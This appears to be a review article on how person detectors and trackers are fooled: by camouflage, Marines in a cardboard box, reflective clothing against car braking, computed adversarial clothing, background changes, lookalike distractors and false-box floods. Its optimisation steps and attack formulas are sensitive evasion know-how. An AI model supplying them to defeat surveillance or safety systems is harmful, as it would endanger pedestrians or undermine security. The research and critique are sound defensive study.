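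Pijarowski and colleagues also tried Grounded SAM, which combines Grounding DINO with a model that traces outlines. In a quick comparison of prompts, "soldier" worked well enough, but "person" and "human" did not. With "soldier" as the prompt, the system scored 0.722 without any training on camouflage, close to HitNet's result after training on 30 pictures of people.

This success depended on there being somebody to find. The confidence threshold was just 0.15, which guaranteed at least one box in every picture. On 1,068 background pictures with no camouflaged object, Grounded SAM wrongly marked 68% of the pixels, while the fully trained HitNet marked 1.7%. A forest path is empty most of the time, so a camera system with Grounded SAM's settings would constantly raise false alarms there, a problem that a benchmark with a person in every picture cannot reveal.

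Among newer datasets, *CPD-UAV* (2026) contains drone pictures of people who blend in with their surroundings, and *Camo-M3FD*, by Velesaca, Mero and colleagues, pairs ordinary pictures of camouflaged pedestrians with thermal ones.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

A well-known story about fooling a detector with an unfamiliar appearance comes from Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about artificial intelligence and military power. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. Squad X, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

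Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, told Scharre that eight Marines tried and "not a single one got detected". Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. The article does not describe how the other three avoided detection.

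These methods exploit different weaknesses. The somersaulting Marines left their bodies in view but moved in a way that the six days of walking had not covered. The box hid almost all of the body, leaving little for a person detector to detect. A human guard would have been suspicious because boxes don't normally move by themselves, but recognising that is a different task from recognising people. The tree hid part of the Marine's body and made him look like part of the surroundings.

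Random misses are unlikely to explain why the somersaults worked. If the approach took five minutes and the system checked ten frames a second, it had 3,000 chances to detect the pair. Even if it recognised them in only 1% of frames, it would have done so about 30 times. Either the detector hardly responded to somersaulting people at all, or the system required a long run of detections before it raised an alert.

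But the story is an official's recollection, with no published data. It also lacks a comparison with the same Marines walking upright over the same ground on the seventh day. If the system had detected all eight of them walking, the disguises would explain its failure. If it had missed most of them, it may simply have been a poor detector. There were also only eight attempts. Even if all eight were independent, zero detections would be statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 31% per attempt, and they probably weren't fully independent, because at least two pairs of Marines worked together.

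Scharre uses the story as an example of distributional shift, in which a system learns from one kind of data and then has to interpret another. He told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what artificial intelligence could do in 2023. The story illustrates how a detector with narrow training can fail, but it gives no failure rate for any current system.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

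A test of cars at night provides better evidence because it compared different clothes under controlled conditions. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) examined systems that are meant to detect a pedestrian ahead and brake if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, publicised the study in January 2025. Earlier IIHS research had found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads.

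The test used three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that was crossing the road. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- a reflective jacket with black trousers
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

Light towers lit the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams with every combination of outfit and lighting, and high beams only with the black outfit and no road lighting.

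The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low beams:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
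| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams and the black outfit, the speed reductions were 40% for the CR-V, 68% for the CX-5 and 100% for the Forester. A 30% reduction leaves the car travelling at 28 km/h.

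The black outfit with and without strips gives the clearest comparison, because the clothes underneath were the same. At 20 lux, the CX-5's average reduction fell from 84% to zero when the strips were added, and the CR-V's fell from 39% to zero. Poor contrast is an unlikely cause, since the strips made the mannequin easier for people to see and nothing hid its body. Strips on the limbs and joints help drivers recognise how a person moves, but David Kidd said they "probably confounded" the cars' sensors.

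IIHS says the cause is not clear. The mannequin may have looked unfamiliar, if the systems had seldom encountered a dark figure crossed by bright lines. Glare from the strips is another possibility, but reflected light alone doesn't explain the CX-5's results, because that car slowed by more than half for the reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey conclude that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle" to handle how pedestrians look at night. Measuring speed can't settle this, because a car would hit the mannequin whether it failed to detect it, detected it too late, or detected it but didn't brake.

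More light did not always help either. With the white outfit, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and the CX-5 did slightly worse as the lighting increased. These results therefore don't show that any one of these outfits is safest for pedestrians, even around these two cars.

The Forester stopped in time in every trial but one, and in that one it still slowed by more than 80%. Equipment already on sale in 2023 could therefore do the task. The study covers only three models, one speed and one mannequin, so it does not show how common the problem is among other cars.

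IIHS's standard night test at the time used mannequins in black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, one step below the Forester's "superior", while the CX-5 had no night rating. A good rating in this test evidently did not guarantee that a car would brake for someone wearing reflective strips, as many road workers do. But road workers' safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, not black, and IIHS says this clothing needs separate tests.

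## Clothing patterns computed to defeat person detectors

The reflective strips in the IIHS test defeated two cars by accident. Researchers can also compute a pattern that deliberately defeats a detector. They search for the arrangement of colours that makes the detector give a person the lowest possible confidence score, then print it on a board or cloth.

### How the search works

Engineers train most detectors by gradient descent. A program measures the detector's errors on a batch of pictures, calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect those errors, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces them. To compute an adversarial pattern, the program leaves the network as it is and shifts the colours of the pattern instead. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, started with a rectangle of random colours, 250 pixels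 by 150. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so there were 112,500 numbers to adjust. Their program repeated these steps:

1. Run the detector on a batch of photographs to locate the people.
2. Paste the pattern onto each person, after randomly changing its angle, position, brightness and contrast.
3. Run the detector again and record its scores for the people.
4. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the 112,500 numbers on those scores.
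5. Shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers the scores.

Each of the 112,500 numbers has very little effect by itself. If the best small change to each one lowered a person's score by 0.000005, and the effects simply added up, changing them all would lower the score by about 0.56, for example from 0.90 to 0.34.

The search looks for the pattern P that makes the following sum as small as possible:

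L(P) = E[s(I, t(P))] + α·V(P) + β·C(P)

- I is a photograph of a person, and t is a random change to the pattern, such as a rotation. The detector's score for the person wearing the changed pattern is s, and E is the average over many photographs and many random changes.
- V(P) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours smooth patterns over fine speckle.
- C(P) adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce.
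- α and β set how much smoothness and printability count against a low score.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) used these three terms for the first printed pattern meant to hide people. The average makes the pattern usable outside the computer. Without it, the search could produce colours that fool the detector in one photograph at one angle but fail as soon as the wearer turns.

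The term s takes some care, because a detector considers hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes around each person. If the pattern suppresses only the strongest one, NMS keeps the next strongest and the person still gets a box. Wu and colleagues therefore added up a penalty over all the candidates:

penalty = Σ max(S + 1, 0)²

S is a candidate's raw score, which is positive when the detector classifies the candidate as a person. Candidates with scores of 2, −0.5 and −3 add 9, 0.25 and 0. The search therefore concentrates on the strong candidates and ignores those already well below zero.

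### From a cardboard square to a whole outfit

Thys and colleagues designed their pattern to fool YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector. They printed it on a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide, which a person held in front of the body. When they pasted the pattern into photographs of pedestrians, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the loss.

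YOLOv2 scores separately whether a box holds any object and what kind of object it is. Attacking the first score left 26% of people detected, while attacking only the "person" score left 78%. One pattern that attacked both scores looked like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. The researchers also filmed the printed square and reported that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, but they gave no count.

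Unlike cardboard, cloth folds as the wearer moves. To account for this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in shirts printed with a checkerboard. They tracked the corners of the squares to measure how the cloth bent from frame to frame, and their program bent each candidate pattern in the same ways as it searched for one that would fool the detector. The team also printed 960 colour samples to learn how printing changes each colour.

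The shirt designed by Xu and colleagues hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of simulated frames and 57% of filmed ones. When the pattern was computed without modelling how cloth folds, it hid the wearer in 48% and 37%. The pattern by Thys and colleagues, printed on the same kind of shirt, did so in 24% and 18%. Xu and colleagues ignored detection boxes that scored below 0.7, so a wearer detected with a score of 0.6 counted as hidden. A tracker such as ByteTrack, which also uses low-scoring boxes, might still have followed that person.

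A pattern on the chest works only while the camera can see the chest. Success dropped sharply when the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, and fell to 32% when the wearer sat down. The obvious remedy was to cover more of the body. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) added the curve of the body to the simulation and reported success of up to 100% with the wearer standing still and 77% with the wearer moving, also against YOLOv2. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues computed a pattern called AdvTexture that covers clothes of any shape, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. In 2023, some of the same researchers introduced AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage.

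In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several of these designs in simulation against YOLOv5, a detector from 2020. They tried the patches both in their original form and repeated over a whole outfit. AdvReal is a more recent patch by another group.

| Pattern | Success as a patch | Success over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
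| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5% |
| Random camouflage, not computed | – | 12.8% |

The original patch did no better here than random camouflage, but the same patch repeated from collar to ankle hid its wearer in most images. Coverage therefore accounts for much of the progress since 2019. The three best results are within a point of one another. AdvTiles performs as well as the gaudier patterns but looks like army surplus clothing.

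AdvTiles builds its camouflage from 76 small tiles, adjusting both the shapes inside each tile and where each tile goes. Choosing a tile is an all-or-nothing decision, so it has no gradient. The program therefore draws the clothes with one definite tile in each place but calculates the gradient from a smooth set of probabilities. It also penalizes mismatched edges, visible seams and heavy use of a few tiles. It then puts the clothes on a three-dimensional model of a person, in street scenes altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night.

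Wang and colleagues' patterns had an average success rate of 86.2% against several person detectors, a figure that seems to come from simulation. The team also had the clothes made. When filmed, the outfit hid its wearer from detection more than 90% of the time from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

### Hiding for a whole walk

Most of these searches treat every image separately, although a camera sees the wearer many times a second. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, computed a shirt, trousers and a hat that were meant to work for an entire walk. They simulated a walking man, used a cloth simulator to move his clothes, and varied the fabric from light and soft to heavy and stiff. Their objective gives each frame the weight

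w = exp(2s) / Σ exp(2s)

where s is the detector's score for the person in that frame and the sum runs over all frames of the walk. If three frames score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14. The search thus works hardest on the moment when the detector is most likely to find the wearer.

The outfit hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 94.7% of simulated frames and 86.2% of frames from 200 filmed clips, but the wearer stayed hidden throughout only 39.6% of the filmed clips. If detections were independent from frame to frame, even a ten-frame clip would have only a 23% chance of passing without one, so the detections evidently cluster in some clips.

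Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on film:

| Version | Frames hidden | Clips hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outfit | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The frame-by-frame version still hid the wearer in most frames but almost never for a whole clip. The researchers attribute the hat's large effect to the detector's reliance on heads. Their simulated cameras also pointed down at 40 to 70 degrees, and from that angle a hat takes up much of the picture.

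Their comparison includes four rival patterns but no ordinary outfit, so some of the 86.2% may be people the detector would have missed anyway. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. AdvCaT, one of the rivals, reached 73.6% in the tests by Wang and colleagues but 40.8% under these raised cameras.

### Defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, tested nine defences, which fall into four kinds:

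- Some clean the image before the detector sees it. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens abrupt colour changes, while IDBD and Jedi look for areas with unusually dense detail. SAC and NAPGuard use a second network that has learned to find adversarial patches.
- FNC and APE limit unusually strong signals inside the detector, because patches tend to produce them.
- Adversarial training changes the detector itself by including attacked images in its training. The version in this test had learned to withstand faint noise spread over the image, and had never been trained on clothing.
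- UDF adds a computed frame to the image to counteract the pattern.

Most of these defenses were developed for small patches, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that they would work less well against larger ones. They tested one defense, FNC, on patches of increasing size. Against patches of the usual size, a detector with FNC was clearly more accurate than an undefended one. The benefit disappeared when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker had designed it to get past FNC.

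The researchers then printed several sets of shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning in a circle four metres from the camera. The detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The attack succeeded on an image if the detector produced no person box with both a score above 0.5 and an overlap with the wearer, measured as intersection over union (IoU), above 0.5. One set of clothes targeted only the undefended detector, while another targeted the undefended, adversarially trained and FNC-protected versions together.

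| Defence | Clothes aimed at the undefended detector | Clothes aimed at three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |

(The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 128ths, so 96.09% is probably right, and the test probably used 128 images.)

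The second set of clothes beat every defence more often than not, including seven that played no part in its design. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same results as no defence at all, presumably because networks trained to find a patch on a person found nothing when the pattern covered the person. SAC also has a cost. In simulation it cut the detector's average precision on people in harmless random patterns from 89 to 48. (Average precision is the mAP score from the camouflage benchmarks, applied to a single category.)

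The first column is more encouraging for defenders. Adversarial training cut the success rate from 96% to 5%, even though the method was general and not designed for clothing. Attackers would mostly fail unless they knew about the defense and computed clothes against it. Such clothes succeed 77% of the time against the defended detector, but only 68% of the time against the undefended one. At the time, Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for detectors facing physical attacks, so training on the clothes themselves is an obvious thing to try.

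Simulation was a poor guide to which defences work, so a defence tested only on a computer may be better or worse than it looks. On simulated images, LGS and IDBD were nearly useless against the first set of clothes, with average precision below 2, yet on film they held the clothes' success to about a quarter. Jedi did best in simulation against the second set but came fifth on film.

### Other detectors and printed cloth

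An attacker rarely knows which detector a camera uses. Thys and colleagues reported that their patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and Xu and colleagues' shirts succeeded only 10 to 13% of the time on a detector they were not designed for. Wu and colleagues got much better transfer in simulation. Their pattern for YOLOv2 lowered the average precision of a Faster R-CNN model from 82 to 22, while a plain grey rectangle lowered it to 50. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues computed their pattern on 10,000 varied photographs, whereas Xu and colleagues used about 2,000 frames from four scenes.

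Patterns did not transfer equally well in both directions. One made for another version of Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's score from 82 to 58, not much below the 66 measured with the grey rectangle. Wu and colleagues also tried part of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* because it resembled their best pattern to the human eye. It did no better overall than plain grey, so a garment that looks like an adversarial pattern may have no special effect.

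Zhou and colleagues computed their outfit's pattern to fool YOLOv3 and tested it on four other detectors, including Deformable DETR. That detector is built on a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models.

| Detector | Simulated frames hidden | Filmed frames hidden |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
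| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

In simulation, the outfit worked almost as well on the transformer as on its original target, YOLOv3. When printed, it lost 28 points on the transformer but only 9 on YOLOv3. Colours shift in printing and real cloth moves differently from simulated cloth, and a pattern may have less margin for such errors on a detector it was not designed for.

The best figure for a newer detector comes from AdvTiles. Its camouflage, computed against YOLOv8, succeeded 63.2% of the time on YOLO26, released in 2026, and 75.8% on the older YOLOv5. It reached 97.2% on FCOS, but FCOS may be an easy target, since it did much worse than Faster R-CNN in tests by Zhang and colleagues even when people wore random patterns. None of these clothing studies tested Grounding DINO or any other open-vocabulary detector (one that searches for whatever the user names). This is a considerable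 gap, given Grounding DINO's lead in detecting camouflaged animals.

### Distance and the camera

The pattern appears smaller in the image as the person moves away from the camera. A person who is 300 pixels tall at 3 metres is 100 pixels tall at 9 metres, and each detail of the pattern covers a ninth as many pixels. The table shows how AdvTiles and random camouflage performed in simulation.

| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage |
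|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% |

Detectors miss more people at long range whatever they wear, so the clothing's effect is the difference between the columns. That difference falls from 79 points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres, and surveillance cameras often film people from farther away. The clothes by Zhang and colleagues did better on film, with an average success of 99% against the undefended detector as the wearer walked towards and away from the camera. However, this showed the clothes from the front and back, the easiest views for the attacker. All the clothing covers less of the image from the side, and most of the defences worked best at that angle.

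The tests also cover few kinds of camera. Xu and colleagues filmed everything on one iPhone X. The Xu, Zhang and Wang teams all reduced their images to 416 by 416 pixels before detection. Another lens, heavier compression or a higher resolution would change how the pattern reaches the detector, but it is hard to tell from these results by how much.

### Garments on sale

In 2026, people were selling or raising money for several garments of this kind. The best known is probably Digital Camouflage, a short-sleeved shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, covered in blurred green and pink shapes. Weckert had earlier made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling 99 smartphones through the city in a wagon. According to Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets*, the shirt costs about $88, and part of the proceeds goes to digital rights groups.

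Weckert made the pattern by trial and error against the YOLO detector. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he says he generated a candidate, measured how confidently YOLO detected the person wearing it, adjusted the pattern and repeated the process until the confidence fell sharply. This method needs only the detector's score, so in principle it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

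There is first-hand evidence that the shirt can work. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, stood before a camera connected to a detector, and the box around him vanished each time he held the shirt in front of himself. *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin*, a newspaper report in taz, describes the same demonstration with Weckert holding the shirt to his chest. But a shirt held up flat is closer to the cardboard square of 2019 than to clothing, and that square's pattern succeeded in only 18% of frames when someone wore it on a shirt. Holding up any shirt also covers part of the body, so the demonstration needs a plain shirt for comparison. Weckert's own pictures show him wearing the shirt among pedestrians with no box around him, but as the artist he could choose which pictures to show.

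The shirt is a response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. Software there alerts officers to movements such as punches, kicks and the drawing of a knife. A four-week trial began in early November 2026. taz reports that the Dortmund company Adesso won the contract, but that doesn't reveal which detector the software uses, or whether it uses a separate one. According to *digital camouflage*, Dutch Design Week's listing for the work, outsiders can't verify how a government system would react to the shirt.

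For Weckert, that is part of the argument. He says the shirt is not a tool for evading the police and does not guarantee anonymity. He asks how far people should trust systems that the public cannot test and that a piece of fabric can fool. He also worries that software which recognises somebody lying on the ground will send the police to homeless people. *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* (Reuter, 2026) describes the trick as less important to Weckert than the criticism of invasive and opaque technology. His objection that the public cannot test these systems holds even if the shirt fails at Kottbusser Tor, but his point about fabric needs evidence that the shirt works on the police system, and nobody has published any.

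In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian knitwear brand Cap_able, points out that people can refuse cookies on a website but not cameras in the street. Cap_able knits its patterns into the fabric of hoodies, trousers and dresses instead of printing them. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist interviewed in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, presented his research on such patterns at the Black Hat conference. His clothing project, noRecognition, had raised more than $130,000 on Kickstarter by the end of August.

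In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the idea cool but worries that it is "mostly security theater". He argues that there is no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may fail when the software changes. He doesn't want people to rely on them by mistake. A critic he quotes agrees that nobody has properly tested the products, but still values them as a visible sign of resistance.

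The research partly supports Schneier's point about new software. A pattern usually loses some of its effect on a newer detector, as AdvTiles did on YOLO26, but not necessarily all of it. His point about testing is harder to answer. The laboratory results show that clothing can defeat a detector, but each applies to one computed pattern made in one way. A buyer would need results for the garment itself, from tests in which someone walks in front of several current detectors, first wearing it and then in ordinary clothes.

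### Faces are a separate problem

These clothes are designed to defeat person detectors, which look for whole bodies, but sellers and journalists often describe them as protection from face recognition. A face recognition system finds a face and compares its features with those of known people. It usually has its own face detector, so it can identify someone whom a person detector misses. A shirt that defeats YOLO still leaves the face visible, so it could block recognition only in a system that looks for faces solely inside the boxes drawn by a person detector.

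Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* presents Cap_able's clothes as a way to fool face recognition, but reports that the company tests them with YOLO, an object detector. Fooling YOLO doesn't show that the clothes fool face recognition. The podcast with Swearingen also has face recognition in its title, although its notes say that detecting people and recognizing faces are different problems.

Designs against face software are older than these clothing patterns. The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair, as a master's thesis in 2010, and designed new looks in 2020 to counter face recognition by neural networks. His designs change how the face looks, which clothing below the neck can't do.

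The system at Kottbusser Tor does not use face recognition, according to a German news agency report that Upworthy cites. But when it raises an alert, officers see the actual footage, and a person in a bright green and pink shirt is easy to pick out.

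## Visual clutter, lookalikes and false detections

The advice to seek out waterfalls and street traffic relies on visual clutter around a person, rather than on changing the person's appearance with a computed shirt. Clutter can disturb a tracker in several ways. A busy or unusual background can keep the detector from finding a person. A distractor, meaning an object or person that resembles the target, can draw the tracker away. A flood of false detections can slow the system until it falls behind the camera. Researchers have measured the effects of backgrounds and distractors in ordinary pictures and video, but they have measured floods of false detections only in designed attacks.

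### Changing only the background

A detector's response to a person depends partly on the background. Background edges can blend into the outline of the body. Training also links objects with the places where they usually appear, so unfamiliar surroundings can lower the detector's confidence that a person is present, even when the person is in plain view.

To measure how backgrounds affect detection, *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) replaced the backgrounds in everyday photographs, kept the objects unchanged, and ran five detectors on the results. The objects included people and many other kinds of things.

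| New background | Average change in missed objects | Range across the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | +13% | −3% to +43% |
| Smooth gradient | +20% | +6% to +51% |
| Blurry noise pattern | +32% | +11% to +67% |
| Photograph of another place | +162% | +90% to +227% |

After a 227% rise, a detector that used to miss 10 objects in 100 misses about 33. The last row comes from a separate set of 1,079 pictures with one object each, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

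The noise pattern did more harm than the solid colour, as expected if busyness matters, but how well the object suited the place also had a large effect. Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how many objects received at least one well-placed box, whatever its confidence score. The count fell by 22.5% in places where the object seldom appears, but by only 3.6% in places with no strong link to it. It fell by 9.9% in the most typical places, perhaps because the pasted object had the wrong lighting or size for a kind of scene common in the detector's training. When a box remained, its score changed by about 3% at most. The detector therefore often produced no box at all instead of a low-scoring one, which leaves a tracker such as ByteTrack with nothing to match to a track.

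Pasted objects can look artificial, so the team also sorted objects in unaltered photographs by how typical their surroundings were. The detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the least typical surroundings than in moderately typical ones. The two groups contain different objects, so some of the difference may come from the objects' size or from things in front of them.

In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to redraw the backgrounds of 1,127 photographs. The average precision of Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 58.0 to 48.1 with coloured backgrounds and to 45.8 with textured ones. Replacing the background at all caused most of the loss, and texture added only about 2 points to it. Backgrounds computed to mislead a model lowered the score to 37.1, even though they were not aimed directly at this detector.

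There is less evidence about people. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) ran driving simulations in which a detector sometimes missed an adult at short range, and tentatively linked these misses to background clutter. Training can reduce the problem. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 altered pictures to a YOLO model's training data and retrained it, the model missed 9 to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration.

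### How a lookalike captures a single-target tracker

A template tracker starts with one picture of the target. A neural network converts this picture into a grid of features, called the template, and does the same for the area around the target's last known position in each new frame. The program then lays the template over every position u in that area and computes

score(u) = Σ T(i) · F(u + i)

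where T(i) is the template's features at point i, F(u + i) is the new frame's features at the matching point, and the sum runs over all points of the template. The scores form a map with a peak where the frame most resembles the template, and the tracker moves to the highest peak.

A lookalike adds another peak. Suppose the target is a cyclist in a yellow jacket who scores 0.90, and a second cyclist in yellow, 60 pixels away, scores 0.80. The tracker stays with the target. Then the target turns side-on, resembles the template less, and drops to 0.72. The second cyclist still scores 0.80, so the tracker switches to that cyclist.

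Many trackers guard against such jumps by lowering the scores of positions far from the last one. If the reduction at 60 pixels is 15%, the second cyclist's score falls to 0.68 and the tracker stays on the correct cyclist. This protection disappears when the two ride close together. After a jump, the search area centres on the wrong cyclist, and the correct one may soon be outside it. Trackers with richer features can still make this error, though they are less likely to than the colour trackers were with red shirts.

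*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) distinguishes lookalikes near the target from similar parts of the same person or object, such as the other hand when the tracker is following one hand. Similar parts mainly make the tracked position less precise. A separate lookalike is a more serious problem, particularly when the target leaves the picture and returns, because the tracker may switch to the lookalike permanently.

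### Remembering the lookalike

SAM 2, a video model that Meta released in 2024, marks the target's pixels instead of drawing a box around it. It compares each new frame with the starting frame and the six most recent ones, which cover a fifth of a second at 30 frames a second. If a pillar hides the target for longer than that, the starting frame is the only stored frame that still shows it.

For every frame, SAM 2 produces three candidate outlines, estimates how well each one fits the target, and keeps the best. Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before a failure, one of the rejected outlines often covered the distractor. Their distractor-aware memory treats this as a warning:

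1. Draw a box around the chosen outline, and a larger box around the chosen and rejected outlines together.
2. Divide the area of the smaller box by the area of the larger one.
3. If the result is below 0.7 and tracking has been steady, store the frame.

For example, suppose the chosen outline fits a box 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and a rejected outline covers a person of the same size standing 60 pixels to the right. The joint box is 110 by 100, the ratio is 0.45, and the tracker stores the frame in one of three memory places reserved for such frames. It then compares new frames with a stored frame that shows both people but has only one marked as the target.

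The team tested this on DiDi, a set of 180 videos they selected from 808 because at least a third of each video's frames contain regions that resemble the target. The videos are ordinary footage of many kinds of target and average about 1,500 frames. In the table, quality runs from 0 to 1 and also reflects how closely the tracker's output fits the target.

| Tracker | Quality | Frames on target |
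|---|---|---|
| TransT (2021) | 0.465 | 67.8% |
| SeqTrack (2023) | 0.529 | 71.8% |
| ODTrack (2024) | 0.608 | 80.9% |
| SAM 2.1 | 0.649 | 88.7% |
| SAM 2.1 with distractor-aware memory | 0.694 | 94.4% |

The new memory halved the share of frames off target, from 11.3% to 5.6%, without any retraining. Skipping frames in which the target was missing and storing only every fifth frame raised the last column from 88.7% to 91.4%, so nearly half of the gain was unrelated to distractors. The steady-tracking condition was also essential. Without it, quality fell to 0.644, slightly below the original, because the tracker sometimes stored a frame in which it had marked the wrong pixels. The colour trackers had a similar weakness when they updated their model after a mistake.

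The distractor-aware memory adds little to SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2. In *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026), SAM 3 had a quality score of 71.4 out of 100 on DiDi by itself, already higher than the repaired SAM 2.1, and 71.8 with the memory. The paper's own system, in which a small network trained by trial and error decides which stored frame to discard, reached 72.0. That system gained much more on VOT-LT2022, a set of long videos in which targets disappear and return, where it rose from 62.8 to 68.3. Better choices about what to store therefore seem to help more with absences than with lookalikes. Lookalikes don't account for all of the 28 points still missing on DiDi, since imprecise outlines also lower the score.

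Attackers can exploit distractors. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) add faint changes to a video that make the target's features more like those of lookalikes already in the scene. SAM 2 drifted off the target 4.4 times as often as under the nearest rival attack. Changing only the starting frame had lasting effects, because SAM 2 never discards that frame. The attacker has to alter the video and know the inner workings of a SAM 2 model, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when somebody simply stands next to a lookalike.

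### Flooding the system with false boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a box only when it overlaps a stronger one, so an attacker can exploit it by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two large, overlapping boxes have centres 10 pixels apart horizontally. If the attack shrinks each box to a width of 8 pixels around its own centre, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) computed image changes that shrink boxes all over the picture. False detections rose to 99.9% of the output, and mean average precision fell to zero. The attack also worked with printed posters.

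Other attacks use false boxes to slow the system down. NMS compares boxes in pairs, so if none of n boxes overlaps another enough for deletion, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) designed a single faint pattern that adds phantom objects to any frame but preserves the real detections, so that operators are slower to notice the attack. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. If processing takes 100 milliseconds, the system has to skip two frames in three or fall steadily further behind.

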